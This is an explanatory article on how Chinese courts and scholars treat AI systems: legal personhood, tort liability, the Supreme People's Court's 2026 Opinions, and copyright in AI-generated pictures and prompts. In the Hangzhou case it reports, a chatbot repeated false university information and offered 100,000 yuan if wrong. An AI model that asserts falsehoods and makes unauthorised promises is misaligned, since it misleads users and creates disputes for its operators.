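# How Chinese courts and legal scholars treat AI systems: authorship, legal status and liability

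## Who counts as a person in Chinese law, and how its courts set rules for AI

China has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI), so its courts decide AI disputes under statutes written to govern what people and organisations do. When an AI system produces a picture, generates a promise or injures someone, judges have to fit the event into the Civil Code, the Copyright Law or the traffic laws.

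On 29 June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave wrong information about one of the campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 US dollars) if the information proved wrong. The information was wrong, and Liang sued the company that ran the chatbot for 9,999 yuan. Song and Wu (2026) report in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* that the Hangzhou Internet Court, in eastern China, dismissed the claim. The judges reasoned that an AI system cannot make a promise in the legal sense because it is not a civil subject (someone or something that can hold rights and duties under the Civil Code).

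An AI system may appear to play other roles besides making promises. A program that turns a few words into a picture looks like an author, and one that proposes a new alloy looks like an inventor. A shopping assistant that accepts an offer looks like a contracting party. A chatbot that generates a false accusation of bribery looks like a wrongdoer, and a car that steers itself looks like a driver or, if somebody dies, perhaps an offender. For most of these roles, Chinese courts and officials rely on the Civil Code's list of civil subjects. The Beijing Internet Court did so for authorship in a case summary, which National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright and Personality Rights* (2025) gives in English. The court concluded that only the three kinds of civil subject can be authors, so an AI model cannot be one. Traffic law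 and criminal law have their own definitions of drivers and offenders. In every role, ruling out the machine leaves the question of attribution, that is, which person or company the law should treat as having acted.

### Civil subjects, capacity and intent

The Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, has three kinds of civil subject. Natural persons are human beings. Legal persons are organisations with their own separate legal standing, such as companies, foundations and state bodies. Unincorporated organisations, such as partnership businesses, can act in their own name but lack that full separate standing. No clause allows a judge to add a fourth kind. China's patent office concluded in its *常见问题解答* (2024), a set of answers to common questions about AI-related patents, that AI cannot hold intellectual property rights because it is not on the list.

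The list includes companies, which have no body or mind, so biology does not explain it. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on Liang's case in Song and Wu's article, gave two reasons why AI is not on it. AI is not biologically human, and current Chinese law has not granted it the status of a civil subject. Only the second could change, and Chinese scholars disagree about whether the legislature should change it. The law can also protect an interest without making its bearer a civil subject. The dead are not civil subjects, but under Article 994 of the code their close relatives can sue over misuse of a dead person's name or likeness, and the Supreme People's Court has confirmed that this covers unauthorised AI replicas.

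Being on the list gives a person or organisation what lawyers call capacity for rights. A newborn has it and can inherit a flat. Selling the flat also requires capacity for conduct, which the code ties to age and understanding. Adults normally have it in full, children from the age of eight have it in part, and younger children have none. Organisations act through human beings, so when a company's legal representative signs a contract, the signature counts as the company's own.

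The seller of the flat must make a declaration of intent, which is an outward expression of the will to create a legal effect, such as an offer or a binding promise. A nod at an auction can be one, and so can a click on a button marked "buy". A parrot that squawks a number in the auction room has not made a bid. Cheng argued that the dispute over whether AI can declare intent is in essence the dispute over whether AI is a civil subject. That seems right for promises the machine makes on its own behalf, but it does not settle every case. The fare on a ticket machine's screen, for example, binds the operator, who put it there. Whether a chatbot's output can bind a company in a similar way is a harder question, which the Hangzhou judges examined separately.

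### Three bases of liability

A tort is a harm that one person does to another outside a contract. Chinese law gives the injured person three bases for a claim, which differ in who must prove what, as the lawyer Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

Fault liability, under Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, is the default. If a cyclist reading a phone runs into a pedestrian, the pedestrian has to prove that the cyclist was careless. Under presumed fault, the defendant has to prove that it was not at fault. If a five-year-old is hurt at kindergarten, the kindergarten has to pay compensation unless it can prove that it looked after the child properly. Strict liability does not depend on fault. If a rice cooker explodes because of a defect, the manufacturer owes compensation even if the factory followed good practice, although the injured buyer still has to prove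 the defect and that it caused the injury. Courts may use presumed fault or strict liability only where a statute provides for it.

The choice between fault and strict liability matters a great deal when AI causes harm, because the system itself has no money and owes no duties. Under fault liability, a loss that nobody could reasonably have prevented stays with the person who suffered it. Strict liability moves that loss to the manufacturer, which probably passes it on in the price of the product. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court confirmed fault as the default for harm involving AI. According to Zhao, it did so because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

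### Which rulings and documents bind a court

Chinese judges decide cases under statutes, and one court's judgment does not bind another as precedent would in England or the United States. The Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, guides the lower courts by other means, which vary greatly in authority.

| Document | Where it comes from | Effect in a lower court |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial interpretation | Supreme People's Court | Has legal force; judges cite it as a basis for their decision |
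| Opinions and similar policy documents | Supreme People's Court | Guide the use of existing law; judges may draw on them in their reasoning, but the legal basis has to be a statute or an interpretation |
| Guiding case | Selected by the Supreme People's Court | Lower courts should refer to it when they decide a similar case |
| Reference case | People's Court Case Database, which the Supreme People's Court runs | Judges should search the database and consider similar cases |
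| Typical case | Any court, or the Supreme People's Court | Persuasive example |

Most of the well-known AI rulings are near the bottom of this table. Many come from the internet courts, which hear disputes that arise online. Hangzhou has had one since 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou since 2018. These courts hear disputes about new technology early, but they are courts of first instance. Nobody appealed in Liang's case or in the Beijing case on AI and authorship, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning in either.

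Courts then publish some of their decisions as typical cases. The Beijing Internet Court issued eight on AI on 10 September 2025. National Law Review notes that the Supreme People's Court had designated only two of them as typical cases, one on synthetic voices and one on virtual likenesses, and that the other six may have limited authority. Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, prefers to convey policy through typical cases because interpretations and other normative documents take longer to prepare, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor, a specialist blog. His court issued or helped to issue nearly two dozen groups of typical cases in the last two months of 2025.

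For many of these cases, the public record is a summary written by the court itself, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. The summaries disguise the parties' names and shorten or omit the losing side's arguments. The one for the Beijing authorship case mentions compensation without giving the amount. Each summary also ends with a passage on the case's "typical significance", which can go further than the dispute required. The authorship case was between a man who had generated a picture and a man who had reused it, but the passage also covers how developers, users and owners might share rights. Because courts select which cases to publish, the published cases are good evidence of the outcomes a court wants others to follow but poor evidence of how often judges elsewhere decide differently. Zhao notes that they sometimes have. Liang's case has reached the wider public in much the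 same way, through a newspaper digest printed with approving comments from a judge of the Hangzhou court and from Cheng.

### The Opinions of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its first set of rules devoted to AI cases, the Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law (the 2026 Opinions), which took effect the same day. The full text, released with the court's press release, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), has 24 articles in five parts. Articles 1 and 2 set out general principles. Articles 3 to 11, the longest part, deal with torts, including face-swapping, false output, defective products and self-driving cars. Articles 12 to 16 cover intellectual property. Articles 17 to 20 cover evidence and include a general provision on crimes committed with AI. Articles 21 to 24 concern the courts' own work,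 including case guidance and cooperation with other authorities.

These articles create no new law. Sun Haoliang, a law professor writing in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), describes them as an adaptation of existing statutes to new settings, not a separate body of rules. A judge who follows Article 3 of the Opinions still decides the case under Article 1165 of the Civil Code. Zhao nonetheless credits them with significant practical authority, which makes sense because the court that issued them can also reopen and correct lower courts' judgments.

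No official explanation is on record for why the court issued a policy document rather than a judicial interpretation, which would have had legal force. Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026) suggests that interpretations are meant to last and therefore take a long time to draft, so a policy document suited the court better. The timetable supports this explanation. The court set up a drafting group in 2025. By March 2026, Li Jian, the head of its intellectual property division, was speaking of a cautious, case-by-case approach (MLex, *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes*, 2026). The court announced the project at a press conference on 20 April (Cao, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*, 2026) and published the text less than five months later.

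The court's Research Office led the work because the subject was wider than intellectual property, though Li's division contributed heavily. The fullest source on the procedure is *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily. The drafters reviewed questions that judges had sent to an internal advice service, the Court Answers Platform, along with entries in the case database and foreign legislation and rulings. They consulted local courts, government departments, companies and academics. They did not consult the general public, which the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor describes as normal for documents of this kind. The blog also speculates that the court timed publication to fit Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda, though no official commentary mentions this.

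The draft then went to the adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body, which reviewed it line by line. The committee approved it on the whole but asked for changes. The drafters added protection for dead people's names and likenesses, wrote a new Article 20 on crimes committed with AI, and made it a duty of the judge to help the parties present their evidence. The Opinions lack the legal force of a judicial interpretation, but the committee that reviewed them also approves those interpretations.

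The court deliberately set no rule on whether AI-generated content can have copyright or whether developers may train models on other people's works without permission. Li told reporters that views had differed widely during drafting, as Liu (2026) records in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. The drafters plan, with the committee's endorsement, to guide lower courts through reference cases and replies on the Court Answers Platform until there is enough experience to set a rule. Until then, litigants will get guidance piecemeal and in its weaker forms. The court did not list whether an AI system could itself be liable among the unsettled questions. The Opinions divide responsibility among developers, providers (the companies that offer AI services to the public) and users.

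Firmer rules on these points would most naturally come from the legislature. The national five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for exploring rules on who owns AI-generated output and on how developers, operators and users should share responsibility. On 11 May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a legislative plan that promises faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the national legislature, released a less committal plan the same day, under which the responsible bodies should continue research and drafting, and deliberation will follow as circumstances permit. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that this makes AI a preparatory item on the legislature's agenda. On 4 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*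 (2026) reported that the government was still promising faster work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation, and that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

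## When Chinese courts treat an AI-assisted work as someone's own

In China, whether someone who makes a picture with an AI tool can object when a stranger posts it online depends on whether the picture is a "work" under the Copyright Law and, if so, who its author is. No statute answers either question for AI output, and the 2026 Opinions leave the matter open. The answers so far come from court judgments, nearly all by trial courts. At first the courts mostly sided with the person who had used the tool. Since 2025 several have rejected such claims, usually because the claimant could not show how the picture was made.

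### The test in the Copyright Law

Article 3 of the Copyright Law defines a work as an original intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that can take a definite form. A generated picture looks like any other picture, so disputes are usually about whether it is original and an intellectual achievement, rather than about its field or form.

An intellectual achievement requires someone's mental effort, so a leaf with a striking pattern is not one. A work is original if the author made it independently and it shows the author's own choices. A tracing fails the first requirement, and an alphabetical list of phone numbers fails the second. Artistic merit does not matter, so a dull holiday photograph can qualify.

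A work also needs an author who is a civil subject, normally the human being who created it. The law treats an organisation as the author if the organisation directs the creation and takes responsibility for the work, and the work expresses the organisation's will. Regulations under the statute define creation as the intellectual activity that directly produces the work, so people who only organise the job, give advice or supply equipment are not authors. Protection begins when the work exists, without registration, and the law presumes that the person whose name appears on it is the author until someone proves otherwise.

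Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a girl at dusk, but copying a particular painting of her takes permission. Prompts, the written instructions a user gives an AI tool, are hard to classify as idea or expression. One judge may see a prompt as only a description of a picture that the machine then makes, while another may see it as the user's way of making the picture. Much of the disagreement between Chinese courts comes from this difference in how they see prompts.

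### Reports and stock-market news

The Beijing Internet Court faced this question in 2019, before the current generation of chatbots. On 9 September 2018, the Feilin law firm had published a statistical report on lawsuits in the film and entertainment industry. According to *国内人工智能著作权纠纷第一案*, a case study from Zhejiang Gongshang University, a user of Baijiahao, the search company Baidu's publishing platform, posted the report the next day without the firm's name and with passages cut. Feilin sued Baidu for 10,000 yuan plus 560 yuan in expenses. Baidu argued that legal-database software had generated the report, so the firm had created nothing that copyright could protect.

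The judges checked this by comparing the firm's article with the report that the database produced automatically. The texts differed, and the firm's lawyers had written the article themselves, so its text was a protected work. The charts were not protected, because their shapes followed from the data. Feilin won an apology, 1,000 yuan in damages and 560 yuan for its expenses, and the appeal court upheld the judgment.

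The judges also considered the automatic report, although Feilin could have won without a ruling on it. They accepted that the report showed some selection and analysis, and therefore a degree of originality. But they held that a work must also be created by a natural person, a requirement that Managing IP's *China* identifies as the core of the ruling. The software's developer had not entered the search terms, and the user had entered nothing else, so the judges found that neither had put any expression of their own into the text and neither could sign it as author. They did think that users who had paid for the software had a legitimate interest in using and circulating its reports, and could state that interest on them.

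A few months later, around the turn of 2020, the Nanshan District Court in Shenzhen decided in favour of Tencent, a technology company that used a program called Dreamwriter to produce financial news. In August 2018 the program wrote a midday summary of the Shanghai stock market, which Tencent published with a note that its robot had written the text automatically. Another company copied the article onto its own website the same day.

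Dreamwriter wrote the article in about two minutes with no human involvement during that time, but the judges counted earlier decisions by Tencent's staff as part of the creative process. The staff had decided which data to feed in, which market events would trigger an article, which templates to use and what style the phrases should have. The judges found the article original because these decisions fixed its form and other people could have decided differently. They treated Tencent as the author because it had organised the team. The company that copied the article had to pay 1,500 yuan, including expenses.

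The Beijing and Shenzhen courts both looked for human choices that had shaped the text, though their rulings can look like opposites on AI authorship. In the Beijing case, the user of a legal database had typed a few search terms into someone else's product, while in the Shenzhen case, Tencent's team had designed how its articles would read. The Beijing judges considered that a person who only gave instructions to a finished tool had contributed nothing of their own. Image generators put far more people in that position, and the same court soon had to reconsider the question.

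### Li v Liu

On 24 February 2023 a man named Li used Stable Diffusion to make a close-up of a young woman that would look like a photograph taken at dusk. Stable Diffusion is a downloadable image model that refines random visual noise into a picture matching a text description. Two days later Li posted the picture on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, under a title that means roughly "the spring breeze brings tenderness". On 2 March a woman named Liu used it to illustrate an article on Baijiahao, after cropping out the watermark that identified Li. Li sued her for an apology and 500 yuan.

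The case depended on what Li did between having the idea and producing the picture. He first chose a base model and added smaller models that push the output towards a particular look. He wrote prompts describing the woman's face and hair, the golden evening light and the grain of photographic film, and negative prompts listing what to avoid, such as cartoons, paintings and badly formed bodies. Then he set parameters including the image size, the number of refinement steps, how closely the model should follow the prompts, and the seed, a number that fixes the random noise from which the model starts. After seeing a first picture, he changed the weight of one of the added models, then the seed, and then added more prompts about the woman's pose and expression. He published the version he liked best.

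The Beijing Internet Court found that the picture was an intellectual achievement because Li had put mental effort into it, from first conceiving it to selecting the final version. On originality, the judges found that the picture differed recognisably from earlier works and that Li's adjustments reflected his aesthetic judgement. When they changed individual prompts or parameters in the courtroom, Stable Diffusion produced different pictures. With no evidence to the contrary, they accepted that Li had completed the picture independently.

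The court held that Stable Diffusion could not be the picture's author because it is not a civil subject. Its developers were civil subjects, but they had only made a tool. They did not intend to make this picture, took no part in producing it, and had given up any claim to users' output in their licence. Li was the author because he had set up the model for his purpose and picked the result, so the picture came directly from his mental effort. On 27 November 2023 (the date given in Chen Yuwen, 2024, *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題*), the court ordered Liu to apologise and pay the 500 yuan. She had infringed Li's right to make the picture available online by posting it, and his right to have his name on it by removing the watermark.

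The judges supported their reasoning with an analogy to photography. Cameras have taken over more and more of the photographer's labour, from focusing to exposure, but a photograph can still be a work if it shows the photographer's choices. The judges saw image generators as a further step in the same direction.

The courtroom test proved that Li's instructions influenced the picture, but not that he determined the details that make up its expression, such as how a strand of hair falls, which the model supplied. The comparison with photography is weak here because a photographer records what is in front of the lens, whereas a user of Stable Diffusion often learns what the picture looks like only after it appears. Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, accepts protection for AI-assisted pictures but stresses this difference, and wants authors to show that they kept reasonable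 control over how their conception became the final image.

The judgment is narrower than its fame suggests. Liu was not a competitor, and the sum involved was tiny. The judges ruled on one picture, which Li had adjusted several times, and he could explain each adjustment. They did not hold that users own everything they generate with Stable Diffusion. They also expected Li, as a matter of good faith, to tell the public that he had used AI, which he had done.

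### Changshu and Wuhan follow

Courts in other provinces soon took the same approach. In February 2023 Lin Chen, a designer in Shanghai, made a picture of half a heart standing on water, with its reflection completing the shape. He used an image generator, then reworked the result several times in photo-editing software. In 2024 he found two companies using the picture in online publicity. The court in Changshu, Jiangsu province, found originality in the scene, setting and colours and held that the picture was a work of fine art. It awarded Lin an apology and 10,000 yuan, the largest sum in this line of cases.

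The protection was narrow, and Lin could object only to copies of his picture. The Changshu judges treated half a heart completed by its reflection as an idea that others were free to use, including for a physical installation on a lake. Lin's case is also easier than Li's because he edited the AI tool's output, and retouching is a familiar kind of human work.

A court in Wuhan reached the same result for a user whose AI-generated picture a technology company had used in its advertising. The judges found that the elements of the picture corresponded directly to the user's prompts and settings, and awarded 4,000 yuan. Cao Bo, who opposes this kind of protection, concedes in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* (2026) that the trend in Chinese courts favours it, and treats the Changshu ruling as a continuation of Li v Liu.

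Copyright in computer-made characters is easier to establish when a team designs them by hand. In another of the Beijing Internet Court's typical cases, a former employee had sold digital models of two virtual humans, one with more than 4.4 million followers. The court protected both characters as fine art because the production team had made its own choices of line, colour and form. The employee appealed and lost. The court's wording is almost the same as in Li's case, but here it did not have to decide how much of the design the software had supplied.

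### The demand for records

In 2025 judges began asking claimants for the kind of proof Li had given. In the Chambers legal guide *Intellectual Property 2026*, Binxin Li, Sally Wang and colleagues (2026) see a clear shift from the relatively liberal stance of 2023 and 2024 towards a stricter one.

A designer named Feng used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of a transparent children's chair shaped like a butterfly, and posted them with the prompts. A company then sold its own butterfly chairs, and Feng sued it in the Zhangjiagang court. Feng could not produce original records of how the pictures were made, and the same prompts produced different chairs in court. The judges concluded that the prompts merely combined a few elements, such as shape and material, and that there was no proof that the final image reflected an individual choice. They dismissed the claim, and the Suzhou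 Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision.

Appeals from both Changshu and Zhangjiagang go to Suzhou, so the court that made this ruling would also review the next such case from either city. But the ruling does not overrule Lin's victory. Lin could point to rounds of editing, and the companies had used his actual picture, whereas Feng was trying to use pictures of a chair to stop the sale of chairs.

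The failed demonstration deserves some caution as evidence. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home with the same model, prompts, settings and seed will normally get the same picture or one very close to it. An online service may use new random noise for each request, and its operator may replace the model without notice. A user who worked for days on such a service could therefore fail to reproduce the picture, while someone who typed six words at home could succeed. Repeating the output shows that a particular set-up produces that picture, but it is little evidence of how much creative thought went into either. Saved prompts and rejected versions are better evidence because they show how the user responded to what the machine produced.

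In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided Li's case, made explicit that claimants must prove their creative effort. A claimant named Zhou had sued over a generated picture of a cat-shaped jewelled pendant. Applying the ordinary rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, the judges required evidence of Zhou's creative thinking, the prompts, and how the output was selected and modified. Zhou had no original records and offered a simulation made afterwards. The judges refused to accept it as a substitute and dismissed the claim, and the ruling was upheld on appeal, according to *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, by the American law firm Schwegman.

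A rule like this changes how claimants usually prove authorship. An illustrator who sues over a drawing can normally rely on the signature and the drawing itself, because a judge can infer from the lines that somebody chose them. A generated picture may look equally accomplished whether it took one short prompt or a week of work. Without records, the judge cannot tell which it was, and a claimant could even invent a creative process for a picture that took ten seconds. The rule disadvantages honest users who saw no reason to save their failed attempts, and it probably also favours studios, which keep project files anyway, over people who make pictures for fun.

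The same court has been more lenient when someone has to prove that AI did not write a text. A platform hid a post of about two hundred characters, about holiday jobs and learning to drive, as unlabelled AI content and barred its author, Tang, from posting for a day. The judges said that a user in this position should normally produce drafts, originals or source files as initial evidence of human writing. They did not require this of Tang, because people do not keep drafts of a comment typed on the spot. The platform controlled the detection software but could not explain the result, and it lost. Tang's claim was for breach of contract, not copyright, but a careful copyright claimant could use the case to argue that courts should ask only for records that a person in that situation could reasonably have kept. Zhou would still have struggled, since most image tools let users save their prompts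 and results.

### Prompts as works in their own right

In November 2025, the Huangpu District Court in Shanghai rejected the argument that prompts deserve protection because the user's creativity lies in them. A cultural company had entered several sets of prompts into an AI platform in August 2022 to generate illustrations, and it later sued others for using those prompts. City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling* reports that they included terms such as an Art Nouveau style of illustration. The judges held that the prompts were unstructured lists of elements. Naming a style, a subject and a material expresses only an idea of what the user would like to see. The company received nothing, and the Shanghai High People's Court later published the decision as a typical case.

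The reasoning depends on how the words were put together, so other prompts could still be protected. A user who writes a page of description with its own sequence, images and phrasing has written a text, and it should not matter that a machine will read it. Even then, copyright would protect only the wording, so a competitor could describe the same scene in different words and generate a similar picture. For companies that sell prompts, secrecy and contracts are therefore likely to be more useful than copyright.

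The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Li v Liu, where the prompts were likewise a comma-separated list of phrases about light, film and hair. If such a list is only an idea, it cannot on its own have supplied the expression in Li's picture. The two results are consistent only if Li's authorship came from the whole process of making choices, adjusting settings, reviewing the results and revising them, with the prompts as one part of it. The Beijing court's later demand for records of selection and modification supports this reading.

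### Short dramas and the criminal law

The definition of a work also matters in criminal courts. Under Article 217 of China's Criminal Law, people who copy or distribute others' works for profit without permission face up to ten years in prison if the gains are large or the circumstances serious. In 2026 a Guangzhou court reached a criminal verdict in a case involving more than 1,700 AI-made short dramas, which are serials made for phones, with episodes of a minute or two.

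A film is in some ways an easier case than a single picture. Even if a model generates every shot, someone usually has to write or choose a script, order and cut the shots, and match them with voices and music, and each of those steps can show separate choices. But a court can hardly examine how each of 1,700 titles was made, as the Beijing judges did with Li's picture. How far a criminal court may rely on the producer's name and general production files is a more serious question than any raised by an award of 500 yuan, because a defendant's liberty depends on the answer.

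### One picture, three ways of making it

Suppose three people each produce the same image of a red lantern above a wet street, and a shop copies it from each of them for an advertisement.

Anna typed "red lantern over a wet street at night" and kept the first picture that appeared. She would probably lose a copyright claim over it, because her prompt is an idea that anyone may use and she changed nothing afterwards. Her best argument would be that choosing to keep the picture was a creative act, since the judges in Li's case mentioned final selection. But Li selected from versions he had altered himself, and no published ruling protects a single unedited output from a short prompt.

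Bo spent an evening on the picture. He moved the lantern off centre, removed a passer-by, asked for a lower viewpoint, rejected thirty versions and corrected the reflection by hand. The service kept timestamped records of his prompts and every intermediate picture, and he saved them. He would probably win under all the rulings so far, including the stricter ones. He could then stop the shop from using his picture, but not from photographing its own lantern. Judging by earlier awards, he might receive between a few hundred and 10,000 yuan in compensation.

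Chen did exactly what Bo did but kept only the final file. In 2023 she might have won by explaining her method and reproducing the picture in court. Today, judging by the rulings in Zhangjiagang and Beijing, a court would probably dismiss her claim even if she reconstructed the picture for the trial. Other evidence might be enough, such as messages in which she showed earlier versions to a friend, an editing file with layers, or an account history that the service could still supply. Her manual correction could also help if the earlier version survives, because a judge could then compare the picture before and after it.

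Chen's picture is no less creative than Bo's. Formally, copyright still arises when a work is created, and the courts have not made records a condition of it. But they have made records the usual way to prove copyright, so the distinction makes little practical difference to someone in Chen's position. Zhang Jinping would go further and make creation records necessary evidence, partly to mark the limits of what the author can claim.

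### Why the Supreme People's Court left the question open

The Supreme People's Court knew of these rulings when it drafted the 2026 Opinions but did not choose between them. Its drafters explained why in a commentary published the same day, which An Ranran (2026) summarises in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. They wrote that users quite often claim copyright in AI output and that courts have ruled differently on these claims. They read Article 3 as requiring human creation, originality and a definite form of expression. Scholars and judges disagree sharply about whether AI-generated content can meet these requirements. The drafters added that no country had yet set a rule on this question that could serve as a precedent.

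The reference to other countries is open to dispute. Zhang Jinping notes that Britain created a category of computer-generated works in 1988, although its legislators were thinking of software that followed rules set by people. Disagreement within China better explains why the drafters set no rule. A rule in favour of protection would have made the trial court's approach in Li v Liu national policy, and a rule against it would have undercut the Changshu and Wuhan awards. Either would have been hard to withdraw. The drafters' list also makes human creation a separate requirement, whereas the Beijing judges in 2023 treated it mainly as part of intellectual achievement. That wording may support a stricter reading, but the drafters did not draw that conclusion.

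The court had another opportunity to address AI output that summer, when it amended its judicial interpretation on copyright disputes with effect from 1 September 2026. The main changes listed in LexisNexis' *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* (2026) concern when a work is available to the public, fair use, and the reprinting of articles in newspapers and periodicals. None of them deals with AI output.

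The Opinions do settle some related questions. A defendant whose AI output copies someone else's work cannot escape liability merely because a machine generated it, and a natural person who makes a creative contribution to an invention with the help of AI is its inventor. Judge Li Jian promised only continued study of whether AI output is itself a work. Meng (2026), in *最高法发布重要《意见》*, quotes him as saying that the court would keep drawing on trial experience, improve the rules and try to build consensus. The State Council's five-year plan for intellectual property adds some pressure by calling for better rules on protecting AI-generated output.

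For now, much will depend on which cases the Supreme People's Court adds to its case database. A case like Li v Liu would encourage judges to look for signs of the user's choices, while one like the Zhangjiagang case would lead them to check the claimant's files first. If the database contains neither kind of case, judges will still have to decide claims using Article 3 and whatever evidence the user kept.

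## Authors and inventors: the arguments, and the answers in other countries

Because the Supreme People's Court has not set a rule, the reasoning in Li v Liu still matters more than a trial court's reasoning normally would. The Beijing judges argued that an image generator is a tool, like a camera, and cannot be an author. They reasoned that Li's choices had shaped the picture, so it expressed him and he was its author.

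Few lawyers in any country think an AI system is the author of what it generates. Chinese scholars disagree about whether the person using it is the author, and the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, thinks that person usually is not.

### Calling the machine a tool

Courts faced the same kind of question about photography long before AI. In 1884 the US Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony could be the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde, even though a machine had recorded it, because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of a child's portrait in 2011, pointing to the pose, the lighting, the framing and the way the photographer developed the picture.

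Both courts looked for what the photographer had decided, and neither made the photographer an author just because a camera is a tool. Similarly, calling Stable Diffusion a tool rules out the machine as author but does not show that the user is one.

The U.S. Copyright Office's court brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), compares the user of an AI system to a collector who tells a painter roughly what to paint, turns down several attempts and accepts the next one. Nobody would call that collector the author. The Beijing judges, however, reasoned that a hired painter has a will of their own, while the model has none and is not a legal subject, so the user is the only candidate for authorship.

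That is true, but the law does not have to recognise anyone as the author. An American appeal court refused copyright in a wildflower garden because its form came from nature. The Beijing Internet Court itself concluded in 2019 that a database's automatic report had no author. Li therefore had to show that he had contributed enough to the picture, and the comparison with a camera could not prove that.

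### How much a prompt decides

The Office argues that a prompt supplies ideas and the machine turns them into expression. Its example is a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and the style, while the model determines the rhymes, the words of each line and the structure.

Its evidence about pictures comes mostly from Midjourney, an online image generator. A single prompt for a white bunny with low ears and a rainbow background produced four different bunnies. Midjourney's instructions warned users that the system would randomise anything they left out, and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office also tried a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*, the prompt did not control details such as the cat's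 pose and expression, the clothes under the robe and an incongruous human hand.

The Beijing judges relied on their courtroom test, in which changing the prompt or a setting produced a different picture. That is weak evidence of authorship, since a collector who asks a painter for a lake instead of a forest also gets a different painting.

In *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026), Wan Yong and Li Yalan of Renmin University in Beijing frame the objection as one of causation. They argue that the machine makes the link between a person's creative act and the result less direct, so judges who examine the machine's contribution are still, in substance, examining the person's. They add that elaborate instructions do not necessarily produce a stable result or establish originality. A five-hundred-word prompt may leave the picture nearly as open as a five-word one if the model could satisfy it in thousands of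 ways.

The objection is strong against a user who types one prompt, but weaker against one who works on the same picture step by step. The Office describes repeated prompting as re-rolling dice and argues, in a passage that National Law Review quotes, that the final output reflects only "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation". This fairly describes how Midjourney worked in 2022. A user could accept a whole image or try again, and the Office found no sign that one prompt influenced how the system handled the next.

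Stable Diffusion gives more control. If the user keeps the model and seed and changes one setting slightly, the next picture usually resembles the last, so the user can adjust the light or the expression and keep much of the rest. Most of Li's changes were of this kind, but when he changed the seed, he was again relying on chance.

The comparison with dice is even weaker for newer tools. Since early 2025, image models have accepted plain instructions to alter part of a picture. The U.S. Copyright Office sets these tools aside in its brief because the case concerns a picture from 2022. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the Office's report, also based its general conclusion on prompts on the technology generally available at the time.

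The line between idea and expression is also a matter of degree. "A woman at dusk" is an idea. A description that specifies where she stands, how she turns her head, where the light comes from and what is behind her starts to define a composition, which copyright can protect in a painting. If the tool follows such a description reliably, the user has decided some of the expression, even though the model drew every detail.

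This seems to me the best version of the argument for Li, but it supports a narrower right than the one he received. He would own the features he chose, and anyone could reuse the details the model supplied. The Beijing judges had no reason to separate the two, because Liu used almost the whole picture. A court would have to separate them if a defendant copied only a background that the model supplied.

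### Choosing the result

The Beijing judges also counted Li's final selection as part of his mental effort. Selection deserves more weight when the person shaped the options. A photographer who picks one frame out of two hundred has composed them all, while someone who picks an attractive piece of driftwood off a beach has shown taste but made nothing. A user who types one line and keeps the best of four pictures is closer to the person on the beach, and one who has steered each version is closer to the photographer.

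Supporters of protection reply that artists have always used chance, and they often cite Jackson Pollock, who dripped and poured paint onto canvas. The Office rejected the comparison because Pollock, though he could not predict where every drop would land, chose the colours, built up the layers and moved the paint himself. The supporters' argument does help a user who develops a picture over many rounds, since an unplanned detail does not cancel the user's other choices.

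### Whether users need copyright at all

Some of the Chinese debate concerns the purpose of copyright. Chen Yuwen, the Shanghai lawyer, supports the ruling in Li v Liu and compares the AI system to a secretary who gathers material and helps the author develop an idea. Chen warns that courts would defeat the law's purpose of encouraging people to create and share works if they focused too much on the proportion that the user contributed.

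Wan and Li Yalan point out that both camps start from this purpose and reach opposite conclusions, so it cannot settle the dispute. They think copyright law only needs to let the AI industry operate normally. An extra incentive, they argue, would be hard to justify to other industries, blur the difference between copyright law and government policy, and discourage people who create without AI. They do not regard stricter treatment of AI output as discrimination, because the same test applies to everyone and the process of making the picture is different.

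Their argument is persuasive for pictures that take almost no effort to make, because people already produce them in enormous numbers without any promise of copyright. It is weaker for a studio that spends months refining a film. Zhang Jinping tries to distinguish the two cases by requiring evidence of reasonable control.

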